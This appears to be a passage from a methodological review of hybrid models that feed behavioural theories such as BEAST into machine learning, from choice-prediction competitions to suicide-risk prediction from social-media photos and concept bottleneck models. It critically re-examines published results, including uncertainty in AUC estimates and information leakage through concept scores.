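| Winner: boosted trees with insights and BEAST's prediction | 23.7 | 6.9 points |
| Best model without machine learning, a variant of BEAST | 22.7 | 7.0 points |
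| Psychological Forest: a random forest with the winner's features | 19.8 | 7.5 points |
| The organisers' own version of BEAST | 18.5 | 7.8 points |
| The only entry without behavioural theory | 15.2 | 8.6 points |

The theory-free entry finished 16th and was significantly worse than the winner. It was the only such entry, so the result also depends on that team's skill. A purely behavioural model finished 15th with a score of 15.4, so starting from theory did not guarantee a high rank either.

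The hybrid's lead over the best pure theory was tiny and not statistically significant. The winner and Psychological Forest used the same features and differed only in the algorithm, yet the winner led by 3.9 observations, almost four times its lead over the runner-up. A team that built the same hybrid with a slightly worse algorithm would have concluded that machine learning made the theory's predictions worse.

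All seven hybrids in the competition used BEAST or a close variant as their foresight. Plonsky and colleagues treat this as a sign of BEAST's quality, but Erev and Plonsky had helped to design it, and the organisers published working code for it months before the deadline, so most people would have started with it. In the previous competition, in 2015, 14 of the 25 entries were variants of the organisers' baseline. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (2016) describes a hybrid that ranked below the baseline and its variants but beat every other entry, including all the purely learning-based ones.

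In CPC18's second track, entrants predicted what 30 particular people would do in problems that other people had already faced. None of the 12 entries beat the simplest method, which was to predict that each person would do what the others had done on average. That average was hard to beat because it came from at least 90 people, while the best model in the main track had an equivalent number of observations of about 24, meaning it predicted about as well as the average of 24 people.

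### Which part of the hybrid does the work?

After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues retrained the winner and Psychological Forest without the insights, and then without BEAST's prediction. Both models predicted less accurately each time. However, the reduced versions kept settings chosen for the full set of features, which put them at some disadvantage.

For the 2015 data, Bourgin and colleagues list a mean squared error of 0.0613 for a random forest given only the numbers describing each gamble. Adding features for BEAST's tendencies reduced the error to 0.0087, and an ensemble that also used BEAST's prediction reached 0.0070. BEAST alone had an error of 0.0099. These features therefore account for most of the improvement, although researchers built the hybrids after the competition's answers were public.

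Plonsky and colleagues applied the same method to two older competitions about simple two-player games. In the organisers' baseline theory, players follow a mixture of seven strategies, such as maximising their own worst payoff or the two players' total payoff. Plonsky and colleagues used each strategy's prediction as an insight and the whole mixture's prediction as the foresight. They trained on 120 games and tested on another 120.

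| Model | Error for the first player | Error for the second player |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 0.00853 | 0.00415 |
| Forest with the foresight but no insights | 0.00985 | 0.00735 |
| Forest with insights but no foresight | 0.00768 | 0.00462 |
| Forest with both | 0.00693 | 0.00400 |
| Best entry in the original competition | 0.00735 | 0.00346 |

The full hybrid, which had both kinds of feature, predicted best in each case. For the first player it beat every entry in the original competition, but for the second it was only 4% better than the theory. The forest that received the theory's prediction without the insights did worse than the theory itself, and its error was 77% higher for the second player. Removing the insights reduced accuracy far more than removing the foresight, so the results from these games don't support the idea that the foresight matters more.

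The design of the random forest probably explains some of this. At each split, a random forest considers only a random third of its features. This one had seven features, the theory's prediction and six numbers describing the game, and the standard software rounds a third of seven down to two. The theory's prediction would then have been unavailable at about five out of seven splits.

### A better theory makes a better feature

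Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with rival theories on the 48 test problems that had known probabilities, using only choices made before any feedback. They scored each theory's predictions directly, then scored a random forest that used those predictions as a feature.

| Theory | Error on its own | Error as a feature in a forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory, predicting a percentage | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
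| Prospect theory, predicting all or nothing | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

In the theory of decision by sampling, people make repeated better-or-worse comparisons, while in the priority heuristic they go through a fixed list of reasons until one determines their choice.

The all-or-nothing version of prospect theory predicts that everyone will choose the gamble with the higher value. If 70% do, it is wrong by 30 points. A forest can learn from the training data that when the theory predicts "everyone", about 70% usually choose that gamble, so a terrible prediction becomes a fairly good feature. A theory that was always exactly backwards would be as useful to a tree-based algorithm as one that was always right, because the algorithm only needs the theory's predictions to differ between cases where people choose differently.

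The table has no row for a forest without any theory, so it can't show how much the weaker theories contributed. BEAST's settings also came from a larger dataset that included choices made after feedback, while the other theories were fitted only to choices made without feedback. And BEAST may not be superior everywhere. Agassi and Plonsky point out that large comparisons have produced conflicting results, with variants of BEAST winning two prediction competitions but a variant of prospect theory coming first in a study by He, Analytis and Bhatia (2022).

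One response to this uncertainty is to give the algorithm every theory's prediction. A CPC18 team added many predictions from versions of prospect theory and regret theory to Psychological Forest, and the expanded model scored 17.2, compared with 19.8 for the original. Another team's mixture of foresights scored 20.6. With only 210 training problems, each extra feature also gives the algorithm another chance to fit noise.

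### Learning only the theory's errors

There is another way to combine the same two ingredients, usually called residual learning. The algorithm doesn't predict the outcome. It predicts the theory's error, and the researcher adds that correction to the theory's prediction:

foresight as a feature: prediction = f(case, insights, theory's prediction)

residual learning: prediction = theory's prediction + g(case)

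The two designs differ most when data are scarce. In residual learning, an algorithm designed to avoid overfitting will set g to about zero if it finds no reliable pattern, which leaves the theory's prediction unchanged. When the theory's prediction is a feature instead, the same algorithm will set f close to the average outcome for everybody, which discards the theory's prediction. For the second player in the games, a correction of zero would have given an error of 0.00415, much lower than the 0.00735 of the forest that had the theory's prediction as a feature. In this respect, residual learning is more like the earlier shrinkage hybrid, which kept the theory's weight and shrank the corrections to it.

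But residual learning does badly when a theory's predictions are informative and badly scaled. Suppose the all-or-nothing theory predicts 100% for some gambles and 0% for others, and the true figures are 70% and 30%. The correction should be −30 points for the first group and +30 for the second. g must learn from the raw payoffs and probabilities which group each gamble belongs to, which means relearning the theory. Giving g the theory's prediction as an input solves this, because a single split on that prediction separates the two groups.

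So a researcher can sensibly start from the theory's prediction and also offer it as a feature. Boosted trees, such as the 978 small trees in the CPC18 winner, suit this well because each tree is fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. Common boosting software lets the user start the sequence from any prediction. The choice of design may not matter much with a theory as good as BEAST, but it should matter when the theory is good and there are only a hundred or so cases.

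### Training a network on simulated choices first

A neural network can absorb a theory without receiving any of its outputs as features. The pretraining by Bourgin and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its effect on small datasets, had three steps:

1. Generate about 85,000 random pairs of gambles that no person has ever seen.
2. Run BEAST on them, and train a network to reproduce its predictions from the payoffs and probabilities.
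3. Continue training on the real choices in very small steps, so that the network moves away from the theory only where the data push it.

With this method, nobody has to split the theory into insights, which takes expert knowledge and has no single right answer. The trained network takes only the description of the gambles as input, but the theory is now spread across thousands of weights, where nobody can read it.

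On the CPC18 test problems, the network's error was 0.0048, 16% below the winner's 0.0057. On the 2015 problems it was 0.0053, against 0.0070 for the best earlier hybrid. Bourgin and colleagues got both results after the answers were public and had searched about 20,000 network settings, so these results are weaker evidence than a blind entry. They also warn that such small test sets are unreliable. When they repeatedly drew sets of 210 problems from a much larger collection, BEAST's measured error varied widely.

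That collection, choices13k, has 13,006 problems. Pretraining on BEAST still lowered the error by 0.0009 with a quarter of the training data, by 0.0003 with half, and by 0.0002 with three quarters. The benefit shrank as the training data grew, as one would expect of a feature or starting point that adds no information.

There may also have been little room for improvement. On average, only 16 people faced each problem. If they varied as much as people in CPC18, sampling error alone would contribute about 0.007 (0.1126/16) of the 0.0095 error, so no model could bring the error to zero.

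### Larger datasets and new experiments

Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) name the winning hybrid BEAST-GB (for gradient boosting) and test it on two large datasets in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the 2019 paper. It predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. They conclude that theory can be useful even when data are plentiful.

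This seems to conflict with the shrinking benefit of pretraining. Both can be true, because how much data is plentiful depends on the problem. Thirteen thousand pairs of gambles are few for a space with a dozen dimensions, particularly when each choice rate is so noisy. BEAST-GB also differs from those networks in its algorithm, its insights and its use of a theory's prediction, so its lead doesn't measure how much the prediction alone contributes.

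Plonsky and colleagues also report that BEAST-GB predicted well where BEAST alone did badly. This fits the earlier finding that a wrong prediction can be a useful feature, and it means the approach is less risky than relying on the theory alone.

BEAST-GB also generalised to experiments outside its training data, and did so better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses the choices observed in one experiment to predict those in another. This is stronger evidence than the transfer of prospect theory between groups of people, because BEAST-GB is a hybrid, and its flexible part might have been expected to spoil the transfer. The evidence is still limited to choices between gambles.

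### Gambles described in words

Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, changed only how people learned about the gambles. They used 1,000 pairs in which a language model had replaced the numbers with a sentence. A sure payment, for example, might be described as consistent but offering no surprises. About 31 people made one choice for each pair, and the researchers held out 100 pairs for testing.

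| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o trained on these choices and on real choices between numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o trained on these choices alone | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o trained on these choices and on 20,000 choices simulated by BEAST | 0.0123 |
| Network on text embeddings | 0.0138 |
| Language model answering as a participant, without a personality | 0.0170 |
| Language model answering with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
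| Regression on BEAST's tendencies, as rated by a language model | 0.0395 |

Theory did not improve any of the results in this table, and methods that relied on it more tended to do worse. Real choices about numerical gambles did help, so the two tasks have something in common that BEAST's simulated choices did not capture. The best models were also fairly close to the lowest error possible. With 31 people making one choice each, sampling error alone produces a mean squared error of 0.005 to 0.008 for true choice rates from 20% to 80%.

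Whether BEAST itself was at fault is less clear. For the regression, a language model read each pair of sentences and judged, for example, which option had the better worst case. This replaced an amount of money with one of three answers (one option, the other, or neither). Marantz and Plonsky acknowledge that their features may have missed key parts of the theory. A theory of choice can be right about how people respond to payoffs and still fail because nobody knows what payoffs they read into a sentence.

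They also ran the comparison on gambles with numbers, using 935 problems from choices13k for training. Here BEAST-GB had the lower error, 0.0094 against 0.0104 for GPT-4o. The test had 104 problems, too few to be confident about a gap of 0.001. It is still notable that a table of features and small trees could match a large language model.

### From the data back to the theory

A flexible model that predicts better than a theory may help identify what the theory is missing. Looking instead at the cases where the theory is furthest from the data mostly turns up flukes if the dataset is large and noisy. When 16 people face each gamble, chance moves the observed choice rate by about 8 percentage points, and among 13,000 gambles the largest gaps between theory and data would exceed 30 points even if the theory were perfect.

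Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing the theory with a trained network rather than with the data. The network smooths across many similar cases, so where it and the theory disagree strongly, the theory has probably missed something predictable. They applied this to a subset of the Moral Machine dataset, some 40 million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare. Among other things, the disagreements suggested that people treat criminals as less than fully human in these dilemmas, and new experiments confirmed this. Binz and colleagues used the same method with Centaur to revise their rule about product ratings.

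The method depends on the network being right where the theory is wrong. But a network can also predict poorly, for example on rare kinds of case, and a researcher who trusted those predictions would change a theory that was working. The follow-up experiments are therefore essential.

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) let networks learn the theories' curves from data. At first, a network could learn any curve for the value of money but kept the rest of expected utility theory. Next, it could also learn the curve for probabilities, as in prospect theory, and finally the value of each gamble could depend on the alternative. The last step improved prediction, so people don't value a gamble in isolation. The researchers then built a readable model with two value curves and two probability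 curves, mixed according to the pair of gambles. It was nearly as accurate as the unrestricted network.

Enke, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) did something similar for two-player games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making*. They trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions in 2,400 games, and it predicted decisions better than the leading theories. They then modified it into a model that people can interpret. Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky stayed closer to the original theory in *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model*. They rewrote BEAST so that an algorithm can learn its settings by gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train networks. This lets BEAST adapt to large datasets and remain readable.

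Language models can now do some of the searching. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short programs that simulate how people, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. A separate step scored each program by how well it predicted real choices, and the language model then produced variations on the best ones. The resulting programs predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written for each species. A search through so many programs will also find some that fit by luck, so testing them on data not used in the search matters even more than usual.

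BEAST and prospect theory probably still miss something predictable in how people choose between gambles. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) measured how well a few simple rules, such as picking the option with the better most likely payoff, could account for the choices of each of 686 CPC18 participants. For 53% of them, the rules accounted for more than they would if the person chose as BEAST predicts. The figure was 62% for prospect theory. But the average excess was only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the figure for prospect theory fell to 23% when Seror allowed for the particular gambles each person faced.

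### How much of this applies outside the laboratory?

Gambles are an unusually favourable case. The payoffs and probabilities describe the problem completely, and researchers know them exactly. BEAST gives a numerical prediction for any pair of gambles, and its designers built and tested it on the same family of problems that the competitions used. The models also predict the average choices of many people, which removes most of the individual variation. The second track of CPC18 required predictions about individuals, as a clinic would, and the theories added nothing to a simple average.

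Sense and colleagues' test of a memory theory on Duolingo users is a better guide to ordinary conditions, since the theory had to predict single answers from real learners. With plenty of data, adding the theory's features barely improved the algorithm's predictions, but it made the algorithm rely less on knowing which user was answering. The share of the algorithm's improvement that came from knowing the user fell from 21% to 6%. That might help it predict answers from new users, but the test included only people who were already in the training data.

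For suicide risk, the first difficulty is that most theories don't produce a prediction. The interpersonal theory names the constructs and describes roughly how they combine. These are insights, in the terms used for gambles, but the theory offers no foresight because it doesn't turn three ratings into a probability.

This may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because trees use only the order of a feature's values. A theory's score therefore only has to rank people correctly, and the product of the three ratings would be enough. It might even help more than the separate ratings, because trees would need many cases to learn that the ratings should be multiplied.

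Researchers could test this with existing data by fitting the same algorithm first with the three ratings and then with the ratings plus their product. The result would be only as reliable as the ratings. A gamble's payoffs are given, but burdensomeness has to be inferred from a questionnaire or from what a person writes. The experiment with gambles described in words suggests that an otherwise successful hybrid can fail when its inputs have to be inferred.

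## Can a deep network measure the concepts that a theory names?

To make predictions from a theory of suicide, a researcher first has to measure how lonely or hopeless each person is. Questionnaires are slow and need people's cooperation, and word lists ignore context. A deep network may do better, because it can use what it learned from other data to score a text or photo for a concept described in ordinary words.

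In the resulting hybrid, a network trained on other data scores each input for concepts, such as sadness, chosen in advance from theory. A simple model, usually a regression, then predicts the outcome from those scores, using weights fitted to the outcome data.

### Scoring Facebook photos for sadness

*Social Media Images Can Predict Suicide Risk Using Interpretable Large Language-Vision Models* (Badian, Ophir and colleagues, 2023), the study of Facebook photos mentioned earlier, used this design. Its 841 users had uploaded 177,220 images in a year, or about 210 each, and 92 of the users reported a high suicide risk.

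The network was CLIP, which its developers trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet to pick the right caption for each image. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The method had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 24 phrases, in nine groups of competing descriptions. One group was "a photo of a sad person" and "a photo of a happy person".
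2. For each image, CLIP divided a total score of 1 among the phrases in a group, such as 0.9 for sad and 0.1 for happy. The researchers used phrases about one person's mood or age only for images of one person, and phrases about relationships only for images of several people.
3. They averaged the scores over all of a user's images, so that 24 numbers represented each user.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to the numbers of 634 users and tested it on the other 207, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

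For comparison, they fitted the same kind of regression to CLIP's embeddings, without any phrases, and to the output of ResNet, an older image-recognition network.

| Inputs to the regression | Mean AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.500 | 51.1% | 50.3% | 12.2% |
| ResNet | 0.623 | 50.8% | 71.1% | 20.3% |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.696 | 49.3% | 81.8% | 27.2% |
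| CLIP scores for the 24 phrases | 0.720 | 51.5% | 82.9% | 29.5% |

About 30% of the people the hybrid flagged were at high risk, compared with 11% of the whole sample. In a population where 1% are at high risk, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean that only about 3% of the people flagged were at high risk. The figures in the last column may also be slightly too high. Random scores should be right for about 11% of the people they flag, but the reported figure is 12.2%, so the researchers probably chose the thresholds using the test users' outcomes.

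### How certain is the improvement?

The narrow confidence interval published for the hybrid's AUC, 0.716 to 0.724, describes the average over 1,000 ways of splitting the same 841 people. Using 100,000 splits would make the interval ten times narrower without adding any people. The t-statistic for the hybrid's gain over CLIP embeddings would also rise, from the 11.4 that Badian and colleagues report to about 114.

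The more useful question is how much the AUC would change with a different sample of people. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates this from the AUC (A), the number of cases (m) and the number of non-cases (n):

standard error² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ mn

Q₁ = A/(2 − A), where A is the AUC, approximates the chance that two random cases both score higher than one random non-case. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random case scores higher than two random non-cases. With an AUC of 0.72, 92 cases and 749 non-cases, the standard error is 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.78. The standard error is larger than the hybrid's gain of 0.024 over CLIP embeddings.

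The gain could still be real. Both models made predictions for the same people, and a sample that happens to be easy for one is probably easy for the other, so the difference between their AUCs is less uncertain than either AUC. A paired test would settle the question by resampling the 841 people many times, recalculating both AUCs each time, and counting how often the hybrid's lead disappears. For a lead of 0.024 to be statistically significant, the two AUCs would need a correlation of about 0.92 across samples. That is possible for two models built on CLIP, but the researchers did not report a paired test.

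The hybrid's lead over ResNet is less likely to be due to chance. The difference in AUC is 0.097, more than twice its standard error even if the two AUCs are uncorrelated. But CLIP embeddings without any phrases beat ResNet by three quarters as much.

### Was it the theory that helped?

Even a real gain over CLIP embeddings might have little to do with theory. A CLIP embedding usually has at least 512 numbers, and each training set contained only about 70 high-risk users. Since fewer inputs mean less variance, almost any sensible way of reducing the embeddings to 24 numbers might have helped. A good control would reduce them without using theory, for example by keeping the 24 combinations of numbers that vary most between users.

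Only eight of the phrases describe the emotions or relationships of people in the photo, the two themes that the researchers took from the interpersonal theory and attachment theory. The other 16 are generic and cover things like brightness, selfies, and whether the image shows an animal. None of the 24 phrases represents burdensomeness or the capability for suicide. Badian and colleagues also tried phrases for other known risk factors, such as drug abuse and earlier suicide attempts, but neither CLIP nor human experts could recognise these factors in the images.

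One of the generic phrases may account for nearly all of the accuracy. In the study's preprint, Badian and colleagues report that "an image of negative feeling" had an average score of 0.42 for high-risk users and 0.34 for the rest. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that difference alone gives an AUC of about 0.71, almost as high as the full model's 0.72. The comparison slightly favors the phrase, because it is the best of the 24 and the figures come from the whole sample. Still, someone without a theory of suicide could guess that suicidal people post gloomier pictures.

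The study also lacked a baseline that used basic facts about the users, such as age. High-risk users were 4.5 years younger on average, and by the same approximation age alone would give an AUC of about 0.61, close to ResNet's. Photos reveal a lot about age, so the models may partly have been detecting age.

Badian and colleagues conclude that at-risk users' images showed more negative emotion and less belonging. The "negative feeling" result supports the first claim. The evidence on belonging is mixed. High-risk users had lower scores for "a photo of a family" (0.25 against 0.29) but higher scores for "a photo of friends" (0.27 against 0.23), where the researchers had expected lower ones. The scores for the relationship phrases add up to a fixed total, so posting photos of friends instead of family would produce both differences. Younger people may simply post more photos of friends.

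The preprint's regression table, which tests several features together, doesn't settle the matter because some of its numbers are inconsistent. The Wald statistic, which measures how clearly a weight differs from zero, should equal the weight divided by its standard error, squared. For "family" that is (−0.036 ÷ 0.0587)², or about 0.4, but the table gives 23.1. For "an image of people" it is also about 0.4, but the table gives 48.8. If the weights and standard errors are correct, neither feature had a detectable link with risk once the other features were in the model.

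The scores may also not measure what the phrases describe. Among users who were not at high risk, the average score for "a photo of sad people" was 0.41. People usually smile in group photos on Facebook, so the score probably reflected something other than sadness. The most direct check would be to have people rate a few hundred of the images and compare their ratings with CLIP's scores.

### Training on the concepts as well as the outcome

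CLIP made it possible to score concepts without collecting examples of them. If researchers have measured the concepts for their own participants, they can instead train a network on those measurements. Ophir and colleagues did this in the second of their two networks for Facebook posts. Besides the suicide questionnaire, their participants had filled in scales for five personality traits, four psychosocial risks (brooding, worry, loneliness and dissatisfaction with life), and depression and anxiety. The network predicted the personality traits first, then used the results to help predict the psychosocial risks, then the two disorders, and finally suicide risk. For test users, it made all these predictions from their posts alone.

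The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 for general suicide risk and from 0.63 to 0.70 for high risk. These are averages over five random splits, and the published intervals are again too narrow. A test set of 151 users contained only about 20 at high risk, so by Hanley and McNeil's formula the average over five splits has a standard error of at least 0.03, whereas the published interval for high risk, 0.690 to 0.707, implies about 0.004. The gain for general risk is clearly large enough to remain convincing after this correction, but the gain for high risk is less certain. The advantage also appeared when the researchers replaced ELMo with BERT, a newer language model.

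The extra scales probably helped because they gave the network more information about each training user. Someone who denies suicidal thoughts may be severely depressed, and a network trained only on the suicide label would learn to treat that person's language as typical of people who are fine. Depression scores correlated with suicide scores at 0.44, so training the network to predict both should make it less sensitive to such unusual cases.

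But this explanation would hold as long as the measurements are informative, even if the theory is wrong about how they lead to one another. Ophir and colleagues tried versions with just one of the three sets of factors, which predicted less well than the full network. They didn't report a version that predicted all 11 factors side by side, without the sequence from personality to disorder, or a version with 11 measurements that no theory recommends. Either would help show whether the theory's structure mattered.

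Grimland and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, built a lexicon of risk factors from the main theories of suicide and used it in training a language model, SR-BERT, on 17,654 chats with a crisis hotline. SR-BERT outperformed the other models they tested. A separate logistic regression linked several factors to suicide risk, most prominently hopelessness, a history of suicide, self-harm and thwarted belongingness.

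People with training but no professional qualification in mental health had classified the chats as suicidal or not. They presumably counted a mention of self-harm as a sign of suicidality, so its importance in the regression may mainly reflect how they classified the chats. The result for belonging is more interesting because loneliness is not in itself a reason to classify a chat as suicidal.

### Concept bottleneck models

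In the network by Ophir and colleagues, information could also flow from the posts to the suicide prediction through shared layers that bypass the named factors. A concept bottleneck model has no such bypass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as:

predicted outcome = f(g(x))

Here x is the raw input, g turns it into scores for k named concepts, and f predicts the outcome from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, g might score bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and f would turn the scores into a grade for arthritis. Each training case needs a label for every concept as well as for the outcome. There are three ways to train the two parts:

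- Independent: train g to predict the true concepts from the input, and f to predict the outcome from the true concepts.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f on the scores that g produces.
- Joint: train both at once to minimise (outcome error) + λ × (concept error).

When λ is close to zero, joint training gives the concept labels almost no weight and produces an ordinary black-box model. The design by Badian and colleagues resembles the sequential method, except that they used CLIP as g without training it on the concepts.

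Koh and colleagues tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The X-ray error is how far predictions typically miss on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade | Birds assigned to the wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
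| Directly from image to outcome | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, where radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the direct model. It reduced accuracy somewhat on birds. But when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that a species no longer appeared in its usual setting, the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50% of the photos, and the direct model misclassified 63%.

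A formula in the same paper indicates when a bottleneck should save data. Suppose that everything is linear, that the outcome depends on d inputs only through k concepts, and that the noise has variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the outcome. In large samples, the independent model's excess error, divided by the direct model's, is at most:

[(k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²] ÷ [σ_Y² + σ_C²]

With 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs, the ratio is at most 0.10 if the concepts have a tenth of the outcome's noise, and at most 0.505 if they are as noisy as the outcome. Bone spurs are much easier to label consistently than loneliness, so the saving should be smaller in psychology. The formula also assumes that the concepts are complete, which we can't guarantee for any theory of suicide.

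### Correcting a concept

Because each score stands for a named concept, unlike the numbers in an embedding, a user can correct a wrong score and see how the prediction changes. Suppose f grades arthritis as 0.4 × spurs + 0.3 × narrowing, and g scores a knee at 3 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, which gives a grade of 1.5. A radiologist who sees that the "spurs" are a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 0.3.

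Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true ones. Correcting two of the 10 concepts reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an informed choice of which concepts to correct could reduce the error more than ten times compared with the existing baseline, for the same number of corrections.

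Corrections can also make a prediction worse. In one jointly trained X-ray model with a small λ, replacing the predicted scores with the true ones slightly increased the error. Training had shifted the scores away from the concepts and towards whatever helped predict the grade, so f had learned to use a "bone spurs" score that no longer measured bone spurs. A bypass causes a similar problem. If a clinician could correct the depression score in the network by Ophir and colleagues, the shared layers would still carry the original evidence to the final prediction.

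Badian and colleagues' model would allow limited corrections. A clinician could correct it when a sad face belongs to an actor in a film still, but with 210 images per user, correcting one would barely change the user's average.

### How extra information leaks through the scores

A concept score can contain information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a network to answer two questions, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. The correct answers were therefore always no, and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But a second network that received only the two scores could tell odd digits from even ones with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

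The scores were probabilities, and small differences between them were informative. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it might get 0.03 for "is it a 4?" where a 0 gets 0.001. The second network could learn that 0.03 often means 9, and that 9 is odd. The first network had finished training before the second one started, so it was never trained to pass on information about odd and even digits.

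Leakage can also hide a gap in the theory. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome depended on three independent concepts, but the model had scores for only two. Predictions from the true values of those two concepts can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999 because information about the third concept had leaked into the scores of the other two. A psychologist who saw such a result might conclude that two concepts are enough to predict the outcome.

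Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept as:

leakage = [I(score, outcome) − I(true concept, outcome)] ÷ H(outcome), or 0 if this is negative

H is the uncertainty about the outcome, and I is how much knowing the score or the true concept reduces that uncertainty. For the digits, knowing the true concepts does not reduce it. An accuracy of 69% implies that the two scores together remove at least 11% of the uncertainty, and all of that reduction is leakage.

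The usual remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no before the final step. Alshami and colleagues found almost no leakage in models that do this, but they often predicted much worse. The most striking case was a dataset with 158 kinds of object and only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. A model trained on the true concepts identified only about 12% of the objects, and yes-or-no models identified 9% to 10%. Models with continuous scores reached 71% to 75%, close to the 77% of an ordinary network, so most of their accuracy must have come from information other than the named concepts. On bird photos, with 112 concepts, the yes-or-no models were about as accurate as the ordinary network.

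Yes-or-no answers don't fully solve the problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot of information about simple data, much as 20 random questions can identify a person.

Leakage does no harm to someone who only wants accurate predictions, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that making a model predict from the named concepts alone can substantially reduce its accuracy. But leakage is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about the concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues describe a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a score for increased tremors. Even if the score is strongly linked to the disease, tremors may not be. Similarly, the weight on CLIP's score for "a sad person" could reflect lighting, age or camera quality. Badian and colleagues could test this by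 converting their scores to yes or no and checking how much accuracy the model loses.

### High concept accuracy for the wrong reason

Alshami and colleagues show that the usual check on a bottleneck model, how accurately it predicts the concepts, can be misleading. Their bird models mostly predicted 95% to 96% of the attributes correctly. But on artificial images in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which was below chance. They had apparently learned to recognise the species and list its usual attributes, which was easy because all birds of a species share the same labels in the standard version of the training data.

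Something similar could happen with people. A network might classify a user as a divorced man in his fifties and assign him the average loneliness of that group. The scores would look accurate on average but would not show which of these men are lonely.

Alshami and colleagues also checked where in an image the evidence for a concept came from. In one dataset of object parts, three methods each traced less than 10% of the evidence to the part itself, although most of the models were correct on 96% to 97% of the parts. The low share is partly due to the methods, which are too coarse for small parts. But a model can also infer a wheel from the rest of the car, and it would then wrongly report wheels on a car that has none.

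### Letting models propose and rate the concepts

Few datasets come with labels for every concept, and paying experts to add them is expensive. Developers therefore often ask a language model to propose concepts and an image-text model such as CLIP to rate them. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such ratings with human annotations for the same list of concepts. The table treats the human annotations as correct. Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and both measures in the table are averages across concepts.

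| Rater | Celebrity faces: precision | Celebrity faces: sensitivity | Birds: precision | Birds: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58% | 65% | 53% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 56% | 54% | 97% | 90% |
| LLaVA | 69% | 67% | 92% | 66% |

The concepts for faces were features such as hair colour, glasses and smiling, which are easier to judge than sadness or loneliness. CLIP, which Badian and colleagues used as their rater, agreed with people only moderately. The models tested were small and chosen partly for their low cost, and the leading models of 2026 would probably do better. But agreement varied greatly between datasets, so good results on birds are weak evidence of how well a model would rate Facebook photos.

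The models predicted well despite poor ratings. Debole and colleagues had them infer a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. Three bottleneck models built on automatic ratings scored 0.97 to 0.99 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, compared with 0.95 for one trained on human labels. The three models' concept scores were much less accurate, but leakage explains how they could still predict gender well.

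Placebo concepts show the problem more directly. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests terms from Roman law and random strings of characters as concepts for ordinary photographs. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces every concept name in an existing model with meaningless text, and the model still classifies some images correctly from one or two "concepts". The rater had looked for each concept only in images of the class it was meant to describe, so a positive rating revealed the class regardless of the concept's name. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a related test, in which researchers shuffle the concept labels between images and retrain the model, so that any accuracy above chance can't come from the concepts.

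The study of Facebook photos had no placebo of this kind. If CLIP's scores for 24 unrelated terms, such as terms from Roman law, predicted suicide risk with an AUC of 0.70, the theory behind the original phrases would have contributed little to the prediction.

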